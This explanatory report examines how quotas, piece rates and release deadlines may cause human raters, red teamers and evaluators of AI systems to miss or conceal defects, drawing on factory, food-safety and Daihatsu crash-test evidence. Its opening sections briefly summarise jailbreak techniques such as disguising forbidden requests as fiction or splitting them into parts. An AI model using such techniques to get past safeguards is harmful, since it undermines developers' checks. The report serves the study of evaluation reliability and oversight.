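# Throughput pressure and hidden defects in AI evaluation and red teaming

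## How people check AI systems

AI evaluation means finding out what an artificial intelligence system can do, how often it goes wrong and what harm it could cause. Companies that build large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these checks during training and again before release. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which people act as adversaries and try to make a system misbehave. The US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its forces played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues recount in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024).

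Software now does much of the checking. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated. People still write the instructions for automated red teaming, and in the paper's simulations the properties of those instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. People also score answers, write test questions, probe for weaknesses and decide what the results mean. What a developer knows about its model therefore depends partly on whether these people report what they find.

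In this report, raters, red teamers and evaluators all look for defects. A defect is a fault that a check ought to find, and it may be in the AI system or in the test itself. A rater is paid to score or compare AI outputs. A red teamer tries to make an AI system behave badly so that the developer can fix the fault. An evaluator, who may be a person or an organisation, tests a model's abilities or safety and reports to the people who decide whether to release it.

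### From training to release

A chat model newly trained on a large amount of text may write fluently but get facts wrong, ignore instructions and explain how to make a poison. To correct this, the developer collects many human judgements about which answers are good. Raters read a prompt and one or more answers, then score each answer for accuracy, tone or safety, or pick the better one. The developer adjusts the model towards the answers that raters prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and collects more scores to see whether the adjustment worked. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on the platforms through which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gathers human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

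Raters commonly earn an hourly wage. In 2025, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found a median of $15 an hour. They recruited respondents through social media and workers' own networks, so the figures may not hold for the whole trade. Other raters are paid per item. In *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025), a study of memory in language models, annotators received $5 for every 40 samples, which the researchers expected to take at most half an hour, or 45 seconds a sample. An annotator who needs twice as long earns half as much an hour. Workers paid by the hour can also face time pressure, since 69% of those surveyed had to meet an average time for each task. A rater who comes across a broken task or an alarming answer can tell a team lead or the vendor's support desk, who decide whether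 to tell the developer.

These scores depend on someone deciding what a good answer looks like. A computer can check much of a program by running it, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, so developers pay specialists to write one. A former freelance journalist who goes by Katya describes the work in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a Chinese version of a feature by Josh Dzieza of The Verge. Dzieza spoke with dozens of workers, according to Longreads. Katya joined several hundred people on a project for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They wrote requests a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed checklist of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Developers can use such checklists to train or test a model. A set of questions with an agreed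 way of marking the answers is called a benchmark.

Specialists usually work by the hour on short contracts, and their rates vary widely. In December 2026, Mercor was offering $80 to $90 an hour for a geophysicist to design and review benchmark questions (AITraining.jobs, *Geophysics Expert*). Two months earlier, recruiters were offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour for training work (PYMNTS, *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, 2026). The client and the data company control the pace of the work and can stop it altogether. Katya, who was training a model for an unnamed client, had to install monitoring software before she began. Two days into the job, the project paused without warning, and a few days later a supervisor announced in its chat channel that it was over. Nobody had told her whose model she was training, because managers spoke only of "the client". If she had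 found a fault in a checklist, she could have raised it with the people who ran the channel, but not with the developer, whose name she did not know.

Once a model answers ordinary requests reasonably, red teamers try to get it to answer requests it should refuse. They disguise a forbidden question as fiction, split it into harmless-looking parts or keep pressing over a long conversation. They then hand over a record of the prompts that worked and the model's responses, often with a judgement of how serious the harm was. Developers and researchers gather such records into datasets and run them against later models, so a prompt that a red teamer leaves out may go untried for a long time. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies this practice through interviews with 22 people who build or reuse the datasets.

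Red teamers differ in who they are and how they work. Some are the developer's salaried employees. Others are outside experts, whom, according to Gillespie and colleagues, companies have sometimes compensated with reputation or free use of the model instead of money. Vendors supply crowdworkers, and over 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Some red teamers are paid only for what they find. Developers run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for each qualifying weakness, and a former worker for the vendor Outlier told AWU-CWA and TechEquity of two-hour slots that paid nothing unless the AI "broke". The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed allowed between thirty minutes and two weeks. OpenAI reports in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 external red teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o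 for several months before its release in 2024. The organiser of the exercise normally sets these limits and receives the findings. An employee who wants to take a finding further may be restricted by a non-disclosure agreement.

Evaluators test whether a model could help someone do something catastrophic, or do it unaided. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes in some detail how one developer does this. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. For chemical and biological weapons, it also brought in specialists, who worked with a version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not mask its abilities. They scored the help it gave from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). Two of the chemists rated the model about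 level with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Honest evaluators can disagree that much, so a low score doesn't by itself show that an evaluator was dishonest.

Internal evaluators are paid employees of the developer. External evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and independent groups, such as METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic (2026) names both organisations in its overview of its voluntary commitments and adds that it may fund third-party evaluations. Evaluators produce scores, a written judgement, or both. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared unpublished material, and METR concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The developer decides when a model is ready for testing and when it will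 go on sale, so it largely determines how much time there is for testing. It also receives most bad results first.

Finally, managers weigh the results, decide whether the imagined model needs more training or stronger safeguards, and release it or hold it back. At Anthropic, outside evaluators' findings feed into the launch decision, and the company's periodic risk reports go to its board and to a trust that can elect directors. OpenAI's leadership can override the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, a power that the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends removing. Managers are salaried, set the release date, and have the final say on any problem reported up to them.

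The route a warning takes can also change while people are relying on it. In 2026 OpenAI broke up its central team for assessing catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* covers the breakup and includes the argument for it, that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and nobody acts on them. Checks are also not limited to public launches, since the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* extend in some cases to models that only the company's own staff use.

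### The contracting chain

Many raters, and some red teamers, don't work for the company whose model they check. The developer contracts with a vendor, which may subcontract part of the work, and the vendor or a subcontractor hires the workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their training methods, quotes Anthropic's statement that the platforms it uses are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". Google buys rating work from GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and takes others from at least seven staffing firms. Three contracts separate a rater at one of those firms, Digitive, from the engineers who will use her scores: her own with Digitive, Digitive's with GlobalLogic, and GlobalLogic's with Google.

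Researchers can stay in close contact with a vendor that manages their annotators. *SAM 3* (2025) describes how the Meta researchers who built an image-recognition system met their vendor every week, checked the work of its annotators and its quality team, and answered its questions about ambiguous cases in a spreadsheet. They revised the guidelines as new cases came up. The vendor set the annotators' hourly wage. It also asked the questions, so an annotator's doubt reached the researchers only if the vendor chose to raise it.

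Formal protections are also weaker further down the supply chain. Anthropic requires suppliers to follow a code of conduct on labour and human rights and to apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Its employees have channels for raising safety concerns, one of them anonymous. A subcontractor's rater is not an Anthropic employee and may have more to fear from making a complaint. Katya, like most of the workers in Dzieza's feature, asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

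### Faults in the model and faults in the test

According to the same Anthropic system card, specialists who asked Mythos 5.1 for help with biological and chemical plans received doses and yields that were guesses, and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles, but readily revised the plans when someone objected. Users who knew enough to object tended to catch the errors, while others carried them into the next step. A rater without the relevant training could therefore approve such an answer in good faith.

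Tests can themselves have defects. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built an evaluation of whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and still get past DNA manufacturers' screening. An automatic grader applies five criteria to designs for each of ten pathogens. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen, well below the level that Anthropic had set even for low concern. Anthropic published the result with a warning that the grader might reject approaches that would work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus. The score could therefore make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

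Reporting a bad grader is likely to be much less welcome than reporting a bad answer from the model. Finding bad answers is the red teamer's job, and each one is one more item for the developer to fix. But a bad grader casts doubt on every result it has produced, including results for models already on sale, and on the work of colleagues who relied on it.

### Pressure to produce, and the price of reporting

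Throughput pressure means any quota, timer, piece rate or deadline that rewards finishing more checks or finishing them sooner. In the story of the imagined model, it is the rater's target time, the annotator's rate per sample and the evaluators' release date. Reporting burden means the blame or loss of time, pay or business that falls on someone who reports a defect. A rater who stops to write up a broken task uses time that may count against her. A vendor that admits its scores are unreliable may lose the client, and a manager who accepts an evaluator's warning may have to explain a delay.

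Pressure to work quickly and disincentives to report defects often occur together, but one can exist without the other. A salaried evaluator with plenty of time may still dread telling a superior that a favourite test is broken. A piece-rate worker may be able to report a faulty task in two seconds and still be paid for it. Pressure can even increase reporting, since a red teamer paid only for findings has a strong incentive to claim one. Predicting what a checker will do requires knowing what that person would gain or lose from each possible entry on the form.

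In factories, audit firms and vehicle testing, throughput pressure has led people to hide defects they knew about. AI evaluation also has timers, piece rates and release dates, and many of its workers have little security and no direct line to the developer. These similarities are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that AI evaluators hide defects too. Even a worker's complaint that five minutes is too short is only evidence of haste, not evidence that anyone knew of a fault and kept quiet. The questions are whether people who check AI systems also hide defects under pressure, and what would stop them.

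## Missing a defect and hiding one

When a checker enters an item as sound and it isn't, the entry is a false pass. Suppose that a rater has forty answers to score, and that one of them recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. That answer can end up in the developer's records as "accurate" in four ways:

- She never does the check. She opens ten answers and marks all forty as accurate.
- She reads the answer and does not notice the dose. This is a miss.
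- She notices the dose and marks the answer accurate anyway, perhaps because the form demands a paragraph of explanation for every error.
- She reports the dose, and a team lead, vendor or manager later deletes the finding, downgrades it or leaves it out of the summary that the developer reads.

Concealment means knowingly leaving out, softening or falsifying a result, so the rater who overlooks the dose isn't concealing anything. Recording a check that nobody did is also concealment. A rater who marks thirty unopened answers as accurate conceals something even if all thirty turn out to be accurate, because the developer now believes that somebody read them.

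When someone senior removes a finding, their motive matters. A writer in the trade publication Quality Magazine recalls rejecting a weld on a pressure vessel, which a more senior inspector then accepted. A senior inspector may overrule a junior in good faith, but one who agrees that the weld is bad and passes it anyway is concealing a defect, even if the junior reported it honestly. The same writer believes that inspectors who falsify results on their own initiative often gain no money by it, and that many want to impress management with how much product they can inspect. He is drawing on his own experience and gives no figures.

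### Borderline cases

A rater with no training in chemistry has to say whether the yield in a chemical recipe is plausible, and she guesses that it is. If the yield is wrong, she has missed a defect, not hidden one, because she didn't notice it. But if she also has to confirm on the form that she looked the figure up, and she does so without having looked, her answer is dishonest because it records a check she never did. If the form has no option for "I can't judge this", much of the blame lies with whoever designed it.

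Suppose a red teamer knows that every successful attack will take her half an hour to write up. Near the end of her shift, she therefore tries only prompts she expects the model to refuse. She knows of no particular fault, so she has none to hide. But if her instructions listed attacks to try and she logs them all as tried, she is concealing that she skipped some. If the instructions left the choice to her, any defect she fails to find is missed rather than hidden, although she deliberately chose prompts that were unlikely to reveal it. A shorter write-up might reduce the problem, but a longer shift would do little.

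Mild wording is harder to classify. An evaluator might discover that an automatic grader accepts a third of all wrong answers, and write that "grading noise may affect some results". That sentence is true, but it is still concealment if she knows her readers will think the fault much smaller than she does. If she doesn't know how far the fault affects the results, she should say so, and her caution isn't concealment. An outsider can rarely tell which it is from the finished text, but a message in which she gave a colleague the figure of "a third" would be strong evidence that she knowingly understated the fault.

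Factory inspection has older terms for such cases. Joseph Juran, an American engineer who was writing about inspectors' errors by 1935, came to divide them into technique, inadvertent and conscious errors. A technique error comes from a lack of skill, knowledge or proper equipment, so the same inspector tends to repeat it. The rater who guesses is making a technique error. An inadvertent error is a lapse of attention, which can happen even to a good inspector. A conscious error is deliberate, and may start with the inspector or with a manager who cares more about shipping the goods than about meeting the specification.

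Juran called one of the conscious errors flinching. The inspector measures a part that lies just outside the tolerance (the largest departure from the design that the specification allows) and writes down a figure just inside it. If a shaft may be at most 10.00 mm thick and the gauge reads 10.01, he writes 10.00. The record is false even if he thinks, perhaps rightly, that the difference is trivial.

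Colleagues and managers can also influence borderline decisions. *An Evaluation of Human Factors Research for Ultrasonic Inservice Inspection* (Pond, Donohoo and Harris, 1998) reviewed research for the US nuclear regulator on people who test reactor welds with ultrasound. It cites earlier work which found that inspectors had come under pressure to change their criteria for recording a signal as a flaw, and that co-workers may seek leniency for a weld made by one of their own. Managers' attitudes and expectations markedly affected how often inspectors erred, even without a direct instruction. An inspector can yield to such pressure without lying, by requiring stronger evidence before he records a flaw.

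### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a checker can tell sound items from defective ones and how readily she calls an item defective. It assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in her. Defective items arouse more on average, but some sound items look odd and some defective ones look fine. She picks a threshold and flags any item that arouses more suspicion than that. A lower threshold catches more defects but also produces more false alarms, which are sound items she wrongly flags.

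If *H* is the share of defective items that she flags and *F* the share of sound items that she flags, the usual measure of ability is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The *z* of 50% is 0, that of 90% is 1.28 and that of 10% is −1.28. Take a batch of 1,000 answers, 50 of them defective. A careful rater flags 45 of the 50, which is 90%, and also 95 of the 950 sound ones, which is 10%. Her *d′* is 2.56.

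Suppose the reviewer is now hurried and flags only 35 of the 50 bad answers. She may have become worse at telling bad answers from sound ones because she is skimming. In that case she could still flag 95 sound answers, and her *d′* would fall to about 1.8. Or she may be as perceptive as before but have raised her threshold for flagging, since each flag takes time. Then her *d′* stays at 2.56 and her false alarms drop to about 20. She catches the same number of defects in both cases, and only the number of false alarms differs.

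The theory also shows that the definition of concealment has no sharp boundary. A rater who is certain that a dose is wrong and passes it has concealed a defect, while one who lets a faint doubt go has used her judgement. A rater's suspicion can fall anywhere between these two, and time pressure gives her a reason to treat a strong suspicion as a faint one.

A checker's threshold can move without any timer or quota. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search mock X-ray images of baggage for target objects. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the proportion of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. People also spent less time searching.

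Later experiments point mainly to the threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which both hits and false alarms fell as targets became rarer, and people answered "absent" more quickly. Searchers also looked directly at fewer objects in each image, so part of the problem is that they stop searching too soon. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

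*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained people, including radiologists and airport screeners. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment with medical images in which even novices did not miss more targets when targets were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

Slowing people down doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Forcing slower responses did not help, nor did having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection of the rare ones, but they also increased false alarms. These experiments used pictures, and the effect may not carry over to reading long answers. If it does, raters will miss a larger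 share of bad answers as models improve and bad answers become rarer, and giving raters more time may not prevent it.

### Inspectors' schedules

The best field evidence on a checker's working day comes from food-safety inspections. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, in Lake County, Illinois, and in Camden County, New Jersey. They reconstructed each inspector's day from the recorded start and end times of the inspections. They then compared the number of violations an inspector cited at an establishment with the number the same inspector cited there on other occasions, which removes any fixed difference between strict and lenient inspectors or between clean and dirty establishments.

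Each further inspection in a day yielded 3.15% fewer violations, so an inspector on her fourth visit would cite about 9% fewer than if it had been her first. Inspections likely to run past the inspector's usual finishing time yielded 5.07% fewer. This second result is weaker because it lost statistical significance when the researchers controlled for the hour of the day. Establishments whose inspections were likely to overrun had averaged 3.1 violations on the previous visit, compared with 2.3 for the rest, so inspectors weren't saving the clean kitchens for last.

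The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020), measures the day's work by time spent inspecting, and citations again fell as that time increased. *Promoting Safety in Food Supply Chains* (Grover, 2024) examined 7,464 inspections by the US Food and Drug Administration. Inspectors detected more violations when more time passed between inspections, although the benefit diminished as the gap grew.

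None of this shows that inspectors hide what they find. Ibanez and Toffel use the word "stringency" for both detecting violations and recording them. In their explanation, fatigue makes an inspector both less thorough and less willing to argue with the owner. She may miss mould in the freezer because she is too tired to look inside, or see it and conceal it because she is too tired to argue. The data contain only the number of violations she recorded, so they can't show which happened. Signal detection theory can't separate the two either, because *d′* can't be calculated without false alarms, and Ibanez and Toffel assume, based on interviews, that inspectors never cite a violation that isn't there.

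People can feel tired without doing worse work. Pond and colleagues cite a study of ultrasonic inspectors who believed that fatigue affected their performance but did no worse in the afternoon than in the morning. Similarly, complaints from AI raters about short timers don't prove that the timers make their ratings worse.

### One record, several explanations

In the earlier batch of 1,000 items with 50 defects, careful checkers notice 45 and report them all. Hurried checkers notice 35 but leave a quarter of those, about 9, unreported, so only about 26 are recorded. The batch now has 24 false passes: 15 missed defects and 9 concealed ones. The record shows only that the recorded defect rate fell from 4.5% to 2.6%, and different events could have produced the same figure.

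| What happened | Items checked | Defects present | Noticed | Reported | Left in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried checkers miss 15 defects and hide 9 | 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 26 | 26 |
| Hurried checkers miss 24 and hide none | 1,000 | 50 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Careful checkers skip 422 items and enter them as sound | 578 | 50 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Careful checkers hide 19 | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 26 | 26 |
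| Managers strike out 19 | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 26 |
| The batch is cleaner | 1,000 | 29 | 26 | 26 | 26 |

A developer will be tempted to believe the last row, particularly just after retraining the model. In *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, Makofske (2022) warns of the same temptation in public health, where a regulator could easily mistake under-reporting by inspectors for an improvement in restaurants.

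Calculating *d′* from the record can mislead too. Suppose the hurried checkers suspect 35 of the defective items and 95 of the sound ones, but don't report a quarter of the items in each group. The record then holds about 26 correct flags and 71 false ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.5 instead of 1.8. An analyst would conclude that the checkers had become worse at spotting defects and might send them for training, although they had noticed 9 more defects than they reported.

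### Telling the causes apart

Rechecking enough of the items shows how many were false passes, but not why they happened. At two American nuclear plants, Shearon Harris and Palisades, examiners failed to report flaws that were clearly visible when others reviewed the recorded ultrasound data. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats these as missed detections to which human factors contributed, and the seven specialists interviewed for it named time pressure among the problems. An examiner may miss a flaw that is plain to a reviewer who knows where to look.

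Time logs are most useful for catching skipped checks. If a rater approves a 400-word answer three seconds after opening it, she hasn't read it. A longer time doesn't prove that she has, since she may have left the answer open while doing something else. Logs also don't show whether a rater who read the answer missed the error or noticed it and kept quiet.

Flinching leaves a different trace, because it moves results from just outside a limit to just inside it. A chart of the recorded measurements shows a cluster at the limit and a gap beyond it. This pattern has exposed falsified pollution readings. After Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades, researchers noticed suspiciously many scores that were just high enough for an A. An earlier study by Makofske also found softening there. When inspectors could deduct either two or four points for a violation, they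 were more likely to deduct two if the grade was at stake.

Bunching by itself is ambiguous, since a restaurant may work just hard enough to earn its A. In his 2022 paper, Makofske used a rule change in Las Vegas to reduce this ambiguity. Restaurants there got an A for ten demerits or fewer. Each critical violation added five demerits, each major violation three, and each minor violation one. From January 2013, minor violations added none, although inspectors still had to record them. A restaurant with ten demerits for serious violations would previously have lost its A over a single minor violation, but now it could have any number of them and keep its A.

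He compared the minor violations that inspectors recorded before and after the change. In restaurants with six or fewer demerits for serious violations, where a few minor ones were unlikely to affect the grade, the records were similar in both periods. In restaurants with eight to ten, he estimates that inspectors had left out 38% to 39% of minor violations before the change, and 90% in restaurants with exactly ten. The same pattern appeared near the limit for a B, which is one reason he attributes it to inspectors and not to restaurants.

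This is strong evidence that the consequences of recording a violation affect whether inspectors record it. It is less conclusive about whether they knew about the violations they left out. The inspection form lists minor violations last, so an inspector who had already counted ten demerits could have stopped looking, like the red teamer who tries only safe prompts. Makofske's explanation is sympathy for restaurants or lobbying by them, neither of which involves haste.

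If haste is the suspected cause, it is better to compare defects by how much effort they take to report. Suppose that 25 of the 50 defects take one click to report, the other 25 need a written case, and both kinds are equally hard to spot. Hurried checkers who report everything they notice will record 17 or 18 of each. If they instead hide a quarter of what they notice, all of it the laborious kind, they will record 17 or 18 of the easy ones and about 9 of the others. The comparison fails if the laborious defects are also harder to spot, as they may well be in AI work, where a flawed chain of reasoning is harder both to see and to explain than a rude word. Checkers who avoid looking for laborious defects would also produce the same figures as checkers who hide them.

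To establish that somebody knew of a defect, an investigator needs a trace of that knowledge, such as a private message, an early draft or a flag that the checker raised and withdrew. Findings that a manager removed are the easiest to trace, as long as the platform keeps the checker's original entry. If the manager's edit overwrites that entry, the record lists only 26 of the 45 defects that the checkers reported, and nobody can tell from it that the others were removed.

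## What quotas and deadlines did to inspection in other industries

*Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) gives one of the clearest early accounts of workers hiding a fault they had found. It describes in detail how workers at an aircraft plant broke one rule of workmanship, a ban on a tool called the tap.

A tap is a hard steel screw that cuts a thread inside a hole. Workers who assembled the wings had to pass a bolt through a plate and screw it into a nut behind. If the hole and the nut were out of line, the bolt would not go in, and the honest course was to stop and have the fault corrected. A worker with a tap could instead cut a new thread in the nut at a slant and screw the bolt in. The joint looked sound, but the damaged nut gripped the bolt less firmly, so vibration in flight could shake the bolt loose. The bolt also hid the original fault from anyone who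 later inspected or repaired the wing.

Workers who reached for a tap already knew that the parts did not line up, so they were concealing a defect, not missing one. Foremen and inspectors knew about the practice too. They tolerated discreet use, which kept wing production moving, and punished people who were careless with the tool. Bensman and Gerver saw the rule-breaking as one of many everyday transactions among people who wanted different things, not as rebellion against the aims of the plant. Their study covered one rule in one plant and can't show whether workers used the tap more when output targets rose.

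Smithsonian magazine's *Tear Down This Wall*, a humorous memoir of the Douglas Aircraft plant in El Segundo, California, describes how workers hid spoiled parts. Anyone who spoiled a part had to take it to a supervisor, who scolded them and put a mark against their name in a black book. Workers began throwing the parts over a row of tall cabinets into an unlit storage area instead. The recorded error rate fell almost to zero, and the supervisors thought their lectures were working. Some years later, photographers working from an overhead crane shone a torch into the storage area and saw the heap. Management removed the cabinets, and the recorded error rate went back up.

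The author may have embellished the story, but it shows that hiding errors and passing defective parts are different things, though easily confused. The workers created no false passes, because the spoiled parts never reached an aircraft. But they falsified the count of errors, which misled management about how well the department was doing. The author and his colleagues hid their mistakes because of the black book, and he doesn't mention a quota.

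### A bonus for speed in Chinese factories

Economists have a standard account of what happens to quality when an employer pays for quantity alone. A worker divides her effort between quantity, *e*₁, and quality, *e*₂. She earns a fixed sum *γ* plus *α* for each unit of *e*₁, and effort costs her *C*(*e*₁, *e*₂), so she chooses the two levels that maximise

*γ* + *αe*₁ − *C*(*e*₁, *e*₂).

Even with no bonus she puts some effort into both, out of concern for the firm or to avoid boredom. The theory assumes that working harder at one makes the other more tiring, so a higher *α* raises *e*₁ and lowers *e*₂. Suppose *x* and *y* are the amounts by which her two efforts depart from the levels she would choose without a bonus, and that departing from them costs her ½*x*² + ½*y*² + ½*xy*. If the bonus is 3 per unit of the first effort, her best choice is *x* = 4 and *y* = −2. She reduces her effort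 on quality only because it makes the rewarded work more tiring.

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tried this on 126 workers in five factories in Fujian province, who were packing clocks and alarms or doing other simple assembly. The factories recorded each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the items and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors to examine every item in secret, either in a separate room or after the workers had gone home.

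After a baseline period, each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus and another with only a letter encouraging her to work hard. Half the workers got the bonus first. The bonus paid a set amount for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24% above normal output, and it added about 40% to base pay. None of the workers knew they were in an experiment.

Output per hour rose by about 26% over the baseline with the bonus and by 9% with the letter. The defect rate, meaning mistakes as a share of all the mistakes workers could have made, was 0.9% during the baseline, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. When the researchers compared each worker with herself, they estimated that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72% relative to the letter. The evidence is stronger for the direction of this effect than for its size. The raw averages differ by only a third, and that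 difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, which makes percentage changes hard to estimate, but the researchers found much the same pattern when they analysed the defect rate directly.

The effect came from the factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, where the bonus raised output by 29% relative to the letter and nearly doubled the defect rate. In factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4%, and the defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already close to their limit. The two groups worked in different factories at different tasks, so other differences may have contributed. If Hong and colleagues are right, a weak response to a new bonus doesn't show that the work is good, because piece-rate workers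 may have given up some quality long before the study.

The letter made workers faster without increasing their defects, at least when each worker is compared with herself. Workers could therefore speed up somewhat without lowering quality, and they began to sacrifice quality when the bonus made doing so worthwhile.

This is evidence only of lower quality. The hidden inspectors counted defects but could not tell whether workers had noticed the ones they made. Nobody had asked the workers to vouch for their items, so they had no record to falsify. The factories still benefited, since the number of sound items rose despite the extra defects, but that gain would matter much less where a single bad item can do great harm.

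### Piece rates under observation

Paying by the piece does not always lower quality. Hong and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Omar Al-Ubaydli and colleagues in which piece-rate workers produced better work than workers on a flat wage. Al-Ubaydli's explanation is that workers rarely know how closely an employer can check their work, so they may take piece rates as a hint that the employer can monitor quality, and work more carefully.

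Other studies that Hong and colleagues discuss fit the same idea. Workers who were paid for each car windscreen they fitted had to refit defective ones at their own expense. When an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline, they sent in their reports much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

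Hong and colleagues warn that some of the studies with reassuring results used temporary or irregular workers, who may not behave like regular staff. Even so, the results suggest that a quota does the most damage to whatever the employer doesn't monitor. For an inspector, that is usually how carefully each item is checked, because the employer sees only the verdict.

### Daihatsu's safety tests

There is far better evidence of what people knew at Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars. A carmaker has to show the Japanese government that a model's design meets safety and environmental standards before mass-producing it for the Japanese market. Officials attend some of the tests, while the company runs others itself and submits the results. In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted that its staff had tampered with a side-impact test on cars for overseas markets, and then appointed two lawyers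 and a former transport ministry official to investigate.

The Daihatsu Third-Party Committee's *調査報告書（概要版）* (Investigation Report, Summary Version, 2023) identifies 174 further irregularities, the oldest from 1989. The committee counted only deliberate acts meant to get a vehicle through certification. Staff entered false information in submitted results in 143 cases, improperly modified a vehicle or the test equipment in 28, and manipulated the original data in three.

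Many of the false entries were for tests that nobody had done. One hybrid model needed a pole crash test on each side. Staff had neither the time nor a spare car for the right-hand test, so they submitted a left-hand result instead. For another model, the regulations required an electronic control unit to sense the collision and fire the airbags. The unit was not ready, so the testers fired the airbags with a timer and submitted the results as valid.

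In a pedestrian-protection test of the Copen, a small sports car, the impact speed came out above the permitted range. A faster impact makes the test harder, but the car still did well enough to pass. The tester nevertheless recorded a speed inside the range to avoid explaining the excess to the examiners. This closely resembles Juran's flinching, except that the tester had no bad result to hide.

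Daihatsu's staff falsified many records, which left the regulator relying on tests that had not taken place, but as far as anyone knows they did not pass many defective cars. *ダイハツ工業（株）の型式指定申請における不正行為の報告について* (2023), a notice from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, relays Daihatsu's own finding that in 141 of 142 cases the vehicle still met the standards or the published figures were still valid. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) identifies the exception as a model whose doors might not unlock as the law requires after a side impact. It adds that an outside testing firm, TÜV Rheinland Japan, confirmed the other results.

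The committee mostly blamed the timetable. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and it set schedules on the assumption that every stage would go well. Styling and design often overran, but the sales date hardly ever moved, which left less time for certification, the last stage. Crash tests also destroy cars, and the company limited the number of test vehicles to save money, so testers often had only one attempt. The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, summed up the prevailing attitude to reporters as "No failure can be forgiven" (Osaki, *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*).

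The full version of the Daihatsu Third-Party Committee's *調査報告書* (2023) describes causes besides the timetable. One employee thought that colleagues had cheated more to avoid being scolded for a delay than to keep to the schedule. Another complained that managers told people who asked for help to work it out for themselves. For many of the crash tests, one department ran the test, wrote the internal report and filled in the certification form, and nobody else checked the form against the report. In 2018, Daihatsu's internal auditors had reviewed certification and concluded that the checks were tight enough to rule out falsification.

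Staff could complain through the company's internal reporting scheme, which received 1,968 submissions between January 2011 and June 2023. The committee found none that pointed to the cheating, apart from a few suggestions about its underlying causes. Of the complaints that led to an investigation in 2022, about 60% were sent back to the department they concerned. The cheating became public only after an insider reported it to an outside organisation.

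The committee interviewed 147 people, searched the electronic records of 37 and surveyed more than 3,600, so its finding that staff acted knowingly is well supported. It found no sign that senior managers had ordered or condoned the cheating, which mostly involved people no higher than group leader. Its explanation of why they cheated is less certain, because employees who have falsified a test have good reason to blame the schedule. The committee also saw irregularities increase from 2014, as the company pushed for faster development, but Toyota had been taking more models from other manufacturers since 2013, and some older evidence had probably disappeared. Without the number of irregularities per test, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from haste and how much from a larger number of tests.

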